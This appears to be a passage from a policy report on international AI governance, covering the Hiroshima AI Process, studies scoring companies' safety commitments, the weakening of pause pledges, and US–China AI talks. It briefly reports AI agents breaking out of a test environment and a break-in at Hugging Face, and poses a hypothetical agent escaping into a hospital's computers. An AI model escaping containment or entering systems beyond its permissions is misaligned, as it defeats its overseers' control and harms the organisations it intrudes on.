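Japan created the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 to bring in governments outside the G7. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced it at an OECD ministerial meeting, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. A Partners' Community of companies and international organisations followed in February 2025. By March 2026 the Partners' Community had more than doubled, while the Friends Group had grown by about a third.

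| Period | Countries and regions in the Friends Group | Organisations in the Partners' Community | Published reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 49 | – | – |
| First half of 2025 | – | 16 | 19 |
| Around the end of 2025 | 58 | 27 | 24 |
| March to May 2026 | 66 | 38 | 25 |

Joining the Friends group is easy because members only have to support "the spirit" of the process. They do not commit to making their companies follow the code or file reports. Of the group's 66 members, 34 attended its March 2026 meeting in Tokyo, along with Brazil as an observer (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends*, 2026).

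The meeting produced a voluntary action plan, which consists mainly of workshops, seminars and websites (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Some projects were new. Singapore offered to work with Japan to compare the code with a guide used in South-East Asia, and SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI. Other entries describe participants' existing work, such as the AI transparency cards published by the software company Autodesk.

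The group does reach governments that the G7 and the OECD do not. Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia and Indonesia sent ministers or officials of ministerial rank to Tokyo. Four months later, Indonesia signed the agreement that founded China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Supporting a G7 text evidently did not stop it from joining a Chinese-led body. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to connect the two, but it also shows that neither commitment required much.

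### How far the precedent goes

The process is a good argument for dividing the work between a political club and a technical secretariat. The G7 could give a mandate within days of a summit, but it had no staff to test a questionnaire, publish the answers or revise the form a year later. The OECD had the staff but needed the leaders' backing to get the attention of OpenAI and Google. The reporting also continued when the G7 presidency passed from Italy to Canada and then to France, because the OECD runs the framework. The G20's AI principles of 2019 had no such division of work.

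The Hiroshima Process is a limited precedent for speed. Seven friendly governments agreed on a code in five months, but the first company reports were not published until almost 18 months later. The code also resembled the governments' existing policies. Their pace is therefore weak evidence of how fast the G20 could move, since China and the United States would have to agree there on matters that divide them.

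Reach is harder to interpret. The Friends Group includes 66 countries and regions, and it gives their officials a common vocabulary and a set of questions to put to companies. But in the theoretical examples, a pact can attract every state if it requires only what they would have done anyway. The Friends Group seems close to that case.

The process offers no precedent for restraint that goes against a company's commercial interests. Filing takes staff time and good security is expensive, but developers have commercial reasons to protect their models from theft even without the code. None of the ten findings in the OECD's summary concerns a developer that delayed, restricted or abandoned a model because of the code. The process also does not show whether companies will accept verification, because nobody asked them to.

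Its defenders can reply that soft law often starts this way and hardens later. The OECD can already request private information and remove a company from the list, so it would not have to build a system of checks from nothing. CAIDP, which belongs to the Partners' Community, has urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law. The 2026 revision could have moved in that direction, but the OECD used it mainly to make filing easier for smaller firms. However, that revision, version 2.0, came out two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the next one will be a fairer test of whether governments want more than self-reporting.

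Japan could hand the code to the OECD because every G7 country is a member. A British government that wanted to repeat the process at the G20 could not do this as easily, because China is not a member and its developers cannot file reports under the present rules. The G20 would have to persuade the OECD to change its eligibility rules and China to accept the OECD as secretariat, or find another body to do the work.

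## Measured compliance with voluntary commitments

The Hiroshima reports record what companies chose to tell the OECD. Independent researchers have also tried to find out whether companies kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Outsiders can't see most of what a company does about risk, so the researchers have mainly scored documents.

### The White House commitments

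In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they would honour the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House set up no system to monitor them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that follow the original wording. They looked for answers in material the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

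The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. Average scores varied even more across commitments than across companies.

| Commitment | Average score | What affected it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Many companies got full marks because they make no such models |
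| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 belonged to a US government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
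| Attacking their own models to find weaknesses | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the White House's list |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it had helped citizens understand the technology |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft | 17% or 23% | The paper gives both figures |

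The two figures for model weights differ because the paper's introduction gives Palantir, a data-analysis firm, no points, while its results table gives the firm full marks. The commitment on model weights, which matters most for keeping a dangerous model from people who would misuse it, has the lowest score under either figure.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, yet a company that protected its models well without disclosing how scored zero. Companies also have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. However, for each of the three questions on model weights, at least one company could answer publicly, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more.

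High scores need similar caution. Where the White House's wording was vague, Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for any constructive step. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI had the highest overall score and full marks for attacking its own models, yet its agents broke out of a test in July 2026, about 18 months after the period the study covers. None of the 30 questions covered whether a company could contain the systems it was testing.

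The scores are also weak evidence of whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Downs and colleagues described this kind of selection in treaties. To measure an effect, researchers would need to know what the companies did before they signed, or how similar companies that never signed behaved.

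### Who published a framework after Seoul

The commitments that companies made at Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check because they included a deadline. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more had joined by February 2025, when the British government last updated the list in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it will measure and manage severe risks. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to state the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and companies had to publish these thresholds before the Paris summit of February 2025.

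In the strongest promise, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), companies undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below its threshold.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found that four companies had published frameworks by September 2024. The Midas Project, a campaign group, reported that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise when the deadline arrived. Its press release appears in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

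By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. That count comes from *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models. Six companies had published nothing that qualified: Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developers 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices without covering severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices.

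All three Chinese signatories were therefore missing, but so were American, European and Emirati ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in the summer of 2026.

### From publishing a policy to following it

The count of 12 frameworks includes any document that broadly fits the description. According to the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), nine of the 12 set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. The frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not include conditions for halting development. So of the 20 companies that promised at Seoul to stop development if they could not control a severe risk, only eight had put such a condition into a published policy.

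A company can also include a condition in its framework but leave itself room to avoid it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, scored the same 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

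These percentages can't be compared with the White House scores, because Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had shown that they did what they promised, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how much the companies had promised. The SaferAI scores also depend on an ideal that the organisation's own researchers helped to design, and a young industry was unlikely to match the practices of nuclear power. It is fairer to compare companies with what their competitors already do. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

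Even a perfect framework only states what a company intends to do. To follow it, the company has to run the tests on time, give honest results to the people who decide, and hold back a profitable model when the results are bad. If a model goes on sale, outsiders can rarely tell whether it passed, whether the company changed the threshold, or whether someone overruled the testers.

The Future of Life Institute tries to measure companies' conduct more directly. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are expert opinions, since the institute set no fixed weights for the indicators and could not verify what companies said about themselves. The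 evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own controls. A more sympathetic panel might have given higher grades, but that would not change the index's more useful finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. All four were among the eight companies whose policies METR had listed as containing conditions for halting development.

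### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

Anthropic came first in both SaferAI's and the Future of Life Institute's assessments, so its change of policy is a good test of how reliable voluntary commitments are. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. In February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

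The company did not need anyone's permission to do this. It had made its Seoul commitments to governments, and the clause on halting development makes no exception for competitors. But each company sets its own thresholds under those commitments, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether a new policy breaks them.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous models slightly later, from less careful companies. Similarly, a state that complies alone in the earlier examples bears the full burden of restraint and gains little. The case against the change is that a pause pledge is valuable mainly because it holds when keeping it is difficult. Two months before the revision, Stelling and colleagues also warned that companies that measure their risks against their competitors' could lower their standards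 together.

Ordinary compliance scores don't detect when a company weakens its commitments. If a company replaces a demanding promise with an easy one and keeps it, a scorer working from the current text will record full compliance. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation, and that without a record of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

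In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that these offers depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause. An agreement among governments could supply those terms, and it would at least show whether the companies meant their offers.

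### How Toronto scores governments

The University of Toronto's G7 and G20 Research Groups score how well governments keep their summit commitments. After each summit, the groups choose some of the leaders' commitments and check what each member does about them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The groups average these scores and often convert the averages to percentages, so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%.

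A score of 50% can therefore mean that every member did part of what it promised, or that half the members did everything and the other half did nothing. The average also gives each member equal weight. If the G7 promised to make frontier developers submit to outside testing and only the United States failed to comply, the other six countries and the EU would get +1 and the United States −1. The score would be 88%, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would face no new duty at home. In the G20, which has 21 members, the score would still be about 90% if the United States and China did nothing and the rest complied.

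Easy promises score well because the scale measures how fully a member did what it promised, however little that was. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes two commitments from the June 2026 G7 summit at Evian that differ greatly in difficulty. Leaders agreed to rely on the group's existing cyber experts to improve information sharing "as appropriate", which a government could do by sending an official to a meeting. They also agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. To comply fully, governments would have to agree on test methods and get developers to submit to them.

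If governments at a summit made nine promises of the first sort and one of the second, and all of them kept the nine but ignored the tenth, the overall compliance score would be 90%. A government that wanted a good record would have reason to prefer this mixture.

The number of commitments is no better as a measure of progress. Digital matters accounted for 47% of the commitments G7 leaders made at Kananaskis, Canada, in 2025 and a smaller share at Evian, but Bitter judges the Evian commitments more substantial. The Toronto scores are most useful for comparing how different members treat the same commitment, or how one member's record changes over time. A single percentage for "AI commitments" would mostly reflect which commitments the researchers had picked.

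### A code with a law behind it and one without

Voluntary codes also differ in what backs them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rated several systems of AI governance on six dimensions. It judged the frontier developers' voluntary commitments to be failing on four, and the American rules for AI in medical devices to be failing on none. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they are consistent with the record of the pause pledges. Safety costs money that a rival can save, so competition weakens a voluntary commitment unless something else sustains it.

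The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 are both voluntary and apply to many of the same developers.

| | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| What stands behind it | The AI Act, which binds developers whether or not they sign | Nothing in law |
| Main demand | A safety framework with measurable levels of risk | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
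| Who receives the results | The EU's AI Office | The company's own board |
| What can follow a breach | A fine under the AI Act | Criticism |
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |

The AI Act imposes legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and signing the code is one way to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the act still applies to the models it offers in the EU. Under the law as adopted, the European Commission could begin fining these companies in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code is also more exact than the Hiroshima code because it requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

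The one-page White House Accord is not legally enforceable, though Donald Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord as "police yourselves".

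The accord is slightly stronger than that summary suggests. It asks for outside auditors and independent oversight by the board, which most companies' frameworks lacked when SaferAI scored them. It also responds directly to the summer's break-ins, because the signatories undertake to stop their models from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. However, the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. Its four layers of control do not include publishing the auditors' findings. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later.

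It is too early to compare compliance with the two texts, but there is some evidence that legal backing affects what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American legal deadlines approached. The deadlines seem to have led to more detailed documents, but the first four companies still weakened their pause pledges, the most demanding promise in them. A law also does not guarantee a good grade, since Mistral, which is based in the EU and subject to the act, came last in the index.

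### What an international code could take from the scores

The White House study's first recommendation is to write each promise so that outsiders can check whether a company has kept it. "Work toward information sharing" is too vague to check, but a promise to tell a named body within 72 hours whenever an AI agent gets out of a test environment would be specific enough. Wang and colleagues also recommend matching promises to what each company does, because a firm that trains no models can't do much about the security of model weights. Their third recommendation is a public report, perhaps six months after signing, on what each company has done about each commitment.

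Governments could add a baseline by having researchers score every company on the day it signs and again a year later, which would show which practices were new and which predated the commitment. Researchers should also publish each developer's results, because an average over 50 companies would hide an important developer's refusal to comply.

Companies also must not have sole control over the text of their commitments. A code could require developers to announce any change to their safety frameworks in advance, with reasons, and could set minimum requirements for those frameworks. Developers would still face competitive pressure to weaken their frameworks, but any weakening would be visible before it took effect. Companies would probably resist these rules, as they resisted rankings in the Hiroshima Process, and some might refuse to sign.

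National law can make developers' promises enforceable even if the international agreement is not binding. California's SB 53 already does this in part by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer writes its own framework, so it has a reason to promise little and use vague wording. Stelling and colleagues also note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. If G20 governments agreed on minimum contents for these frameworks and each wrote them into its own law, a developer could not lower its obligations below that minimum by rewriting its framework.

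This would also suit China better than another round of corporate pledges. All three Chinese companies that signed at Seoul missed the deadline, and the Future of Life Institute attributes Z.ai's grade largely to Chinese regulation rather than the company's own initiative. Companies that follow the state's lead are more likely to comply with a Chinese government rule than with a pledge they made abroad.

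## What the United States and China have done

Any minimum rule for frontier developers will depend mainly on the US and Chinese governments. The UN scientific panel estimates that the United States accounts for about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for about 15% (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). This is close to the earlier example, in which states A and B mattered far more than the other 18.

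Neither government has published the terms on which it would restrain its developers, so outsiders have to infer them from what each has done. An act reveals more when the government gives up more to do it. A government gives up almost nothing by endorsing a nonbinding declaration. It loses some goodwill by refusing one that its allies have signed, and stopping its companies from selling chips to a large customer costs money.

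| Text or vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Endorsed | Not a G7 member |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Proposed | Co-sponsored |
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Proposed |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Signed but did not ratify | Took no part |
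| Military AI summit in Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed the text | Declined |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Declined | Endorsed |
| Military AI summit in A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |
| UN vote on the scientific panel's members, February 2026 | Against | For |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Stayed out | Proposed, signed and ratified |

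### The American record

The Biden administration made all the American endorsements of 2023 and 2024. It accepted the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm, backed the Hiroshima code and proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. These endorsements obliged it to do little, because only the Council of Europe's convention among these texts could bind a government, and the United States has not ratified it.

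The American tone changed within weeks of Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025. At the Paris summit, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. That September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026, the United States forced a vote on the members of the UN's scientific panel and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it.

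But the Trump administration has accepted some international texts on AI. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration the same month it voted against the panel. In June 2026 it hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its own initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, where the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. In July it sent a White House adviser to the UN's Global Dialogue. According to Tanner and colleagues, she spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

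The US administration accepted texts that were voluntary and mostly promoted the use of AI. It resisted proposals that would give a UN body standing to judge the technology. The committee vote of 25 November 2026 is weaker evidence of this pattern than it appears, because the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than Washington would like, objected to the same draft.

### American interests

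Trump's officials most often give the lead over China as their reason. Trump, whose preferred word for AI in general is "superintelligence", told the UN General Assembly in September, "Whoever wins superintelligence, wins" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, argues that the American lead is also the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On that view, even a limit that bound both countries equally could look like a loss, much as state A in the earlier example might refuse a profitable pact that let its rival catch up.

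Export markets are a second interest. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, partly to keep them from depending on a rival's. Pax Silica serves the same purpose, as does the $85 million that Trump announced in November for AI in the region of the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan). A government with this strategy has little reason to want an international rule that slows its developers' sales.

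The two interests can conflict. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips and required new licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought buyers there might pass the chips on. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had wanted a looser rule, but Bessent won after months of argument and a spying scandal around the chipmaker Nvidia. The administration therefore put the lead ahead of sales this time.

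A treaty is difficult for any US president because two-thirds of the Senate must approve it. Public opinion is less of an obstacle than it was. In the midterm elections, voters from both parties showed that they opposed the unchecked growth of data centres, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), and a run of technical outages led Trump to replace his cyber director. He may therefore want an AI agreement that he can show to voters, provided it doesn't hold back American companies.

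The United States' distrust of the UN is part of a broader complaint about international bodies. The 2025 Action Plan criticises these bodies, among them the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20, for burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and for letting Chinese companies influence technical standards. The United States also has a practical reason to dislike the General Assembly, where it has one vote out of 193 despite having three-quarters of the computing power. It can be more relaxed about the G20, where it has a veto by custom, and the OECD, where it has a say over every text.

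### The Chinese record

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China calls for an equal right for every country to develop AI, respect for national sovereignty and a larger role for developing countries. China also supports testing systems according to risk and discussing a new international institution within the UN. It opposes exclusive groups, and the use of "technological monopolies" and unilateral measures to disrupt supply chains. The initiative names no country, but this description fits the chip controls the United States had introduced a year earlier. It could equally cover limits on access to models, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep their services out of China.

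China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, on the day Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. Most of its 13 points are about spreading AI through computing infrastructure, shared data, open-source models and help for poorer countries. In the point on safety, China proposes that governments assess risks, sort systems by risk and share information about threats, but it proposes no limit on development.

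China has promoted these ideas among sympathetic partners. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, issued a statement on AI that put the UN at the centre of global governance. Two months later the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group whose strongest members are China and Russia, affirmed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. Neither text restricts anybody, which helps explain why India and China both accepted them.

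At the UN, China proposed the 2024 resolution on capacity-building and voted for the scientific panel. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 a Chinese government research academy used a UN meeting in Geneva to launch an initiative to pool methods of evaluating AI models. China has no seat in the network of AI safety institutes, so it has good reason to build a testing community elsewhere.

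### What China gains from the UN

The UN suits China for some of the same reasons that the United States dislikes it. Developing countries have most of the votes, they want access to technology more than they want restrictions, and many of them are potential customers for Chinese AI. China gives up little by supporting them, and doing so lets it present itself as the defender of universal institutions while the United States votes against those institutions.

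China's attachment to the UN has limits, however. It founded an organisation in Shanghai outside the UN system and was the first to ratify it. It also declined to endorse the text of either military AI summit in the table. Most of its AI proposals at the UN concern help, standards and discussion, which suggests that it may not want the UN to have real authority over AI.

A binding agreement might still require less of China than of the United States. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required many public-facing generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch. These rules mostly concern political content, so they offer limited protection against a system that escapes its developers' control. But an international duty to test models before release would extend a practice that Chinese companies already know, whereas the American framework for early government access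 to models is voluntary. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes pre-release testing as a subject for the next stage of US–China talks.

### Chips and the missing bargain

American officials say export controls are not up for negotiation. Beijing regards the controls as an attempt to contain China's rise. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "will certainly bring them up", because the controls are the main obstacle to China's progress in AI.

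The dispute removes the most obvious bargain, in which the United States would give China access to advanced chips in return for restraint. In the earlier example, side payments kept a pact together when state B would otherwise have lost too much from restraint. But advanced chips would also help China train the models that the pact was meant to limit, so an American negotiator could reasonably refuse to offer them.

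Export controls also reduce what the United States would gain from an agreement. They already slow Chinese training to some degree, and Washington gives up only sales. A treaty limit would do the same only if American developers accepted a limit too. This advantage may not last. Bessent thinks China is many years behind in chips, but he also says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200s they can buy under licence because they are trying to build their own supply. The more they succeed, the less the controls will slow Chinese training and the more Washington would gain from an agreed limit.

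For now the chip dispute puts the talks at risk. Days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two countries' trade truce is due for extension by 10 January.

### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former American official, calls that meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow, and neither government had to disclose anything to keep it.

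Trump and Xi announced in Beijing in May 2026 that official talks would resume. Hass took this as a sign that both leaders expected some progress by their next meeting in September. On 20 September, Bessent, Vice Premier He Lifeng and their teams discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

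The mechanism assigns the AI talks to officials who also negotiate tariffs and farm purchases. These officials have direct access to their presidents, which specialist diplomats often lack. But either side could easily delay the AI talks to gain an advantage in trade, or cancel them in a trade dispute.

The summit of 25 September in Washington produced a channel through which each government would alert the other to serious AI incidents, and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Chinese officials call it the China–US AI Dialogue.

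The two sides use different names partly because of Trump's taste, but the difference could matter if they ever have to define what an agreement covers. China claims that it wants specialised AI for its industries, not an all-powerful general system. It says that American companies are the ones pursuing superintelligence and that the danger comes from them. Chinese officials might therefore take an agreement on "superintelligence" to be about American models, while American officials would mean AI in general.

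### What the incident channel still lacks

A channel for warnings is useful only if both governments know when to use it. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a test in California and entered a hospital's computers in Shanghai. The channel would give Washington someone to call, but neither government has published guidance on whether such a case qualifies, how soon Washington must call or how much it must reveal.

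Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carried a commentary that raised the same gaps. The commentary, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November talks agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and the consequences of not reporting. It also called for more countries to have a voice. According to Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese participant said that time had been short in September and that both sides had left the specifics for November.

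Bessent's agenda overlapped with this one. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The overlap is encouraging because testing and incident reporting require neither country to give up a model. However, the channel could be used to warn of an incident only after a developer had noticed it, and OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face incident.

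### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Their governments described the results differently.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should remain under human control, with no mention of military limits |
| New rules | "Joint guardrails", without details | More cooperation on AI |
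| Wider governance | Opposition to "globalist regulation" | The UN as the main channel |

Bessent made the claim about military AI on television the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese account mentions human control but names no limit on weapons. The American account is also unclear about what counts as human involvement. A commander might be allowed to approve a whole operation and leave the choice of targets to software, or might have to confirm every strike. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

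Trump announced the "joint guardrails" on 20 November. His use of the word marks a change from September, when he was reluctant to add any. But he did not describe their content or give a timetable, and KJZZ describes the trip as a whole as producing agreements to keep talking.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Bessent had planned to discuss testing standards and the alert channel with He in Shenzhen, and after the trip Bessent referred to a conversation with the Chinese side, which may have served as the exchange. But on 24 November Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, still described the dialogue as set for that month, and United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as the 27th. Neither government has published an outcome or announced a postponement. A meeting may well have happened quietly, since both sides wanted to preserve good relations before the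 G20 summit. If it did, it has not yet produced a text that other governments could use.

### What public conduct can't reveal

A government's refusal to sign a text doesn't show what it objected to. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris statement, but Vance attacked excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement had too little on global governance and national security.

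Endorsements are even harder to interpret, as the G20's AI principles showed. China may have accepted the Bletchley Declaration because it took catastrophic risk seriously, or only because it wanted to take part in the meeting.

Public acts also hide disagreement within a government. Trump told reporters that his advisers held "two different views" on the chip rule and that neither was wrong. The rule that followed reflects the view that prevailed that week. Chinese officials presumably disagree with one another too, but reporters hear much less about it, so Beijing's policy can look more settled than it is.

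The most important unknown is how each government would respond to a serious offer from the other. Neither has publicly had to answer a proposal for equal limits on training with inspectors in both countries. Until someone proposes such a deal, a government that would accept it can behave exactly like one that never would. Each government's support for or opposition to central global governance is weak evidence of how it would respond, because a two-state deal with mutual inspection would need no global authority.

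### First step or substitute

On one reading, the bilateral talks have to come before any wide agreement. R. David Edelman, who takes part in a long-running unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, expects US–China talks to stay "at the forefront of this global dialogue" because the two countries have the most to gain and lose. He also doubts that international organisations can keep pace with the technology when national governments already struggle to. The theoretical example supports his view, since no group of smaller states in it could replace A and B.

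A multilateral agreement on AI doesn't always require a prior agreement between the United States and China. Both accepted the G20's AI principles in 2019 and the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 without one, so it evidently isn't needed for shared principles. It almost certainly is needed for limits on development, because neither country will hold back its developers just because a UN majority voted for it. Other countries could start reporting incidents without the United States and China, but would miss the incidents that matter most.

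The second reading is that the talks replace a broad agreement. Trump said that he and Xi, "the two of us", would make guardrails, and he continued to oppose global regulation. A deal between the two presidents would let him respond to public worry about AI without giving any international body a say. At a press conference in Beijing in September, a reporter asked whether the dialogue fitted the American model of governance better and marked a change in China's position. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports the foreign ministry spokesman's answer that the UN should remain the main channel and that China would also talk to Washington. China has a practical reason to mean this, since it has just persuaded dozens of developing countries to join an organisation by promising them a larger voice.

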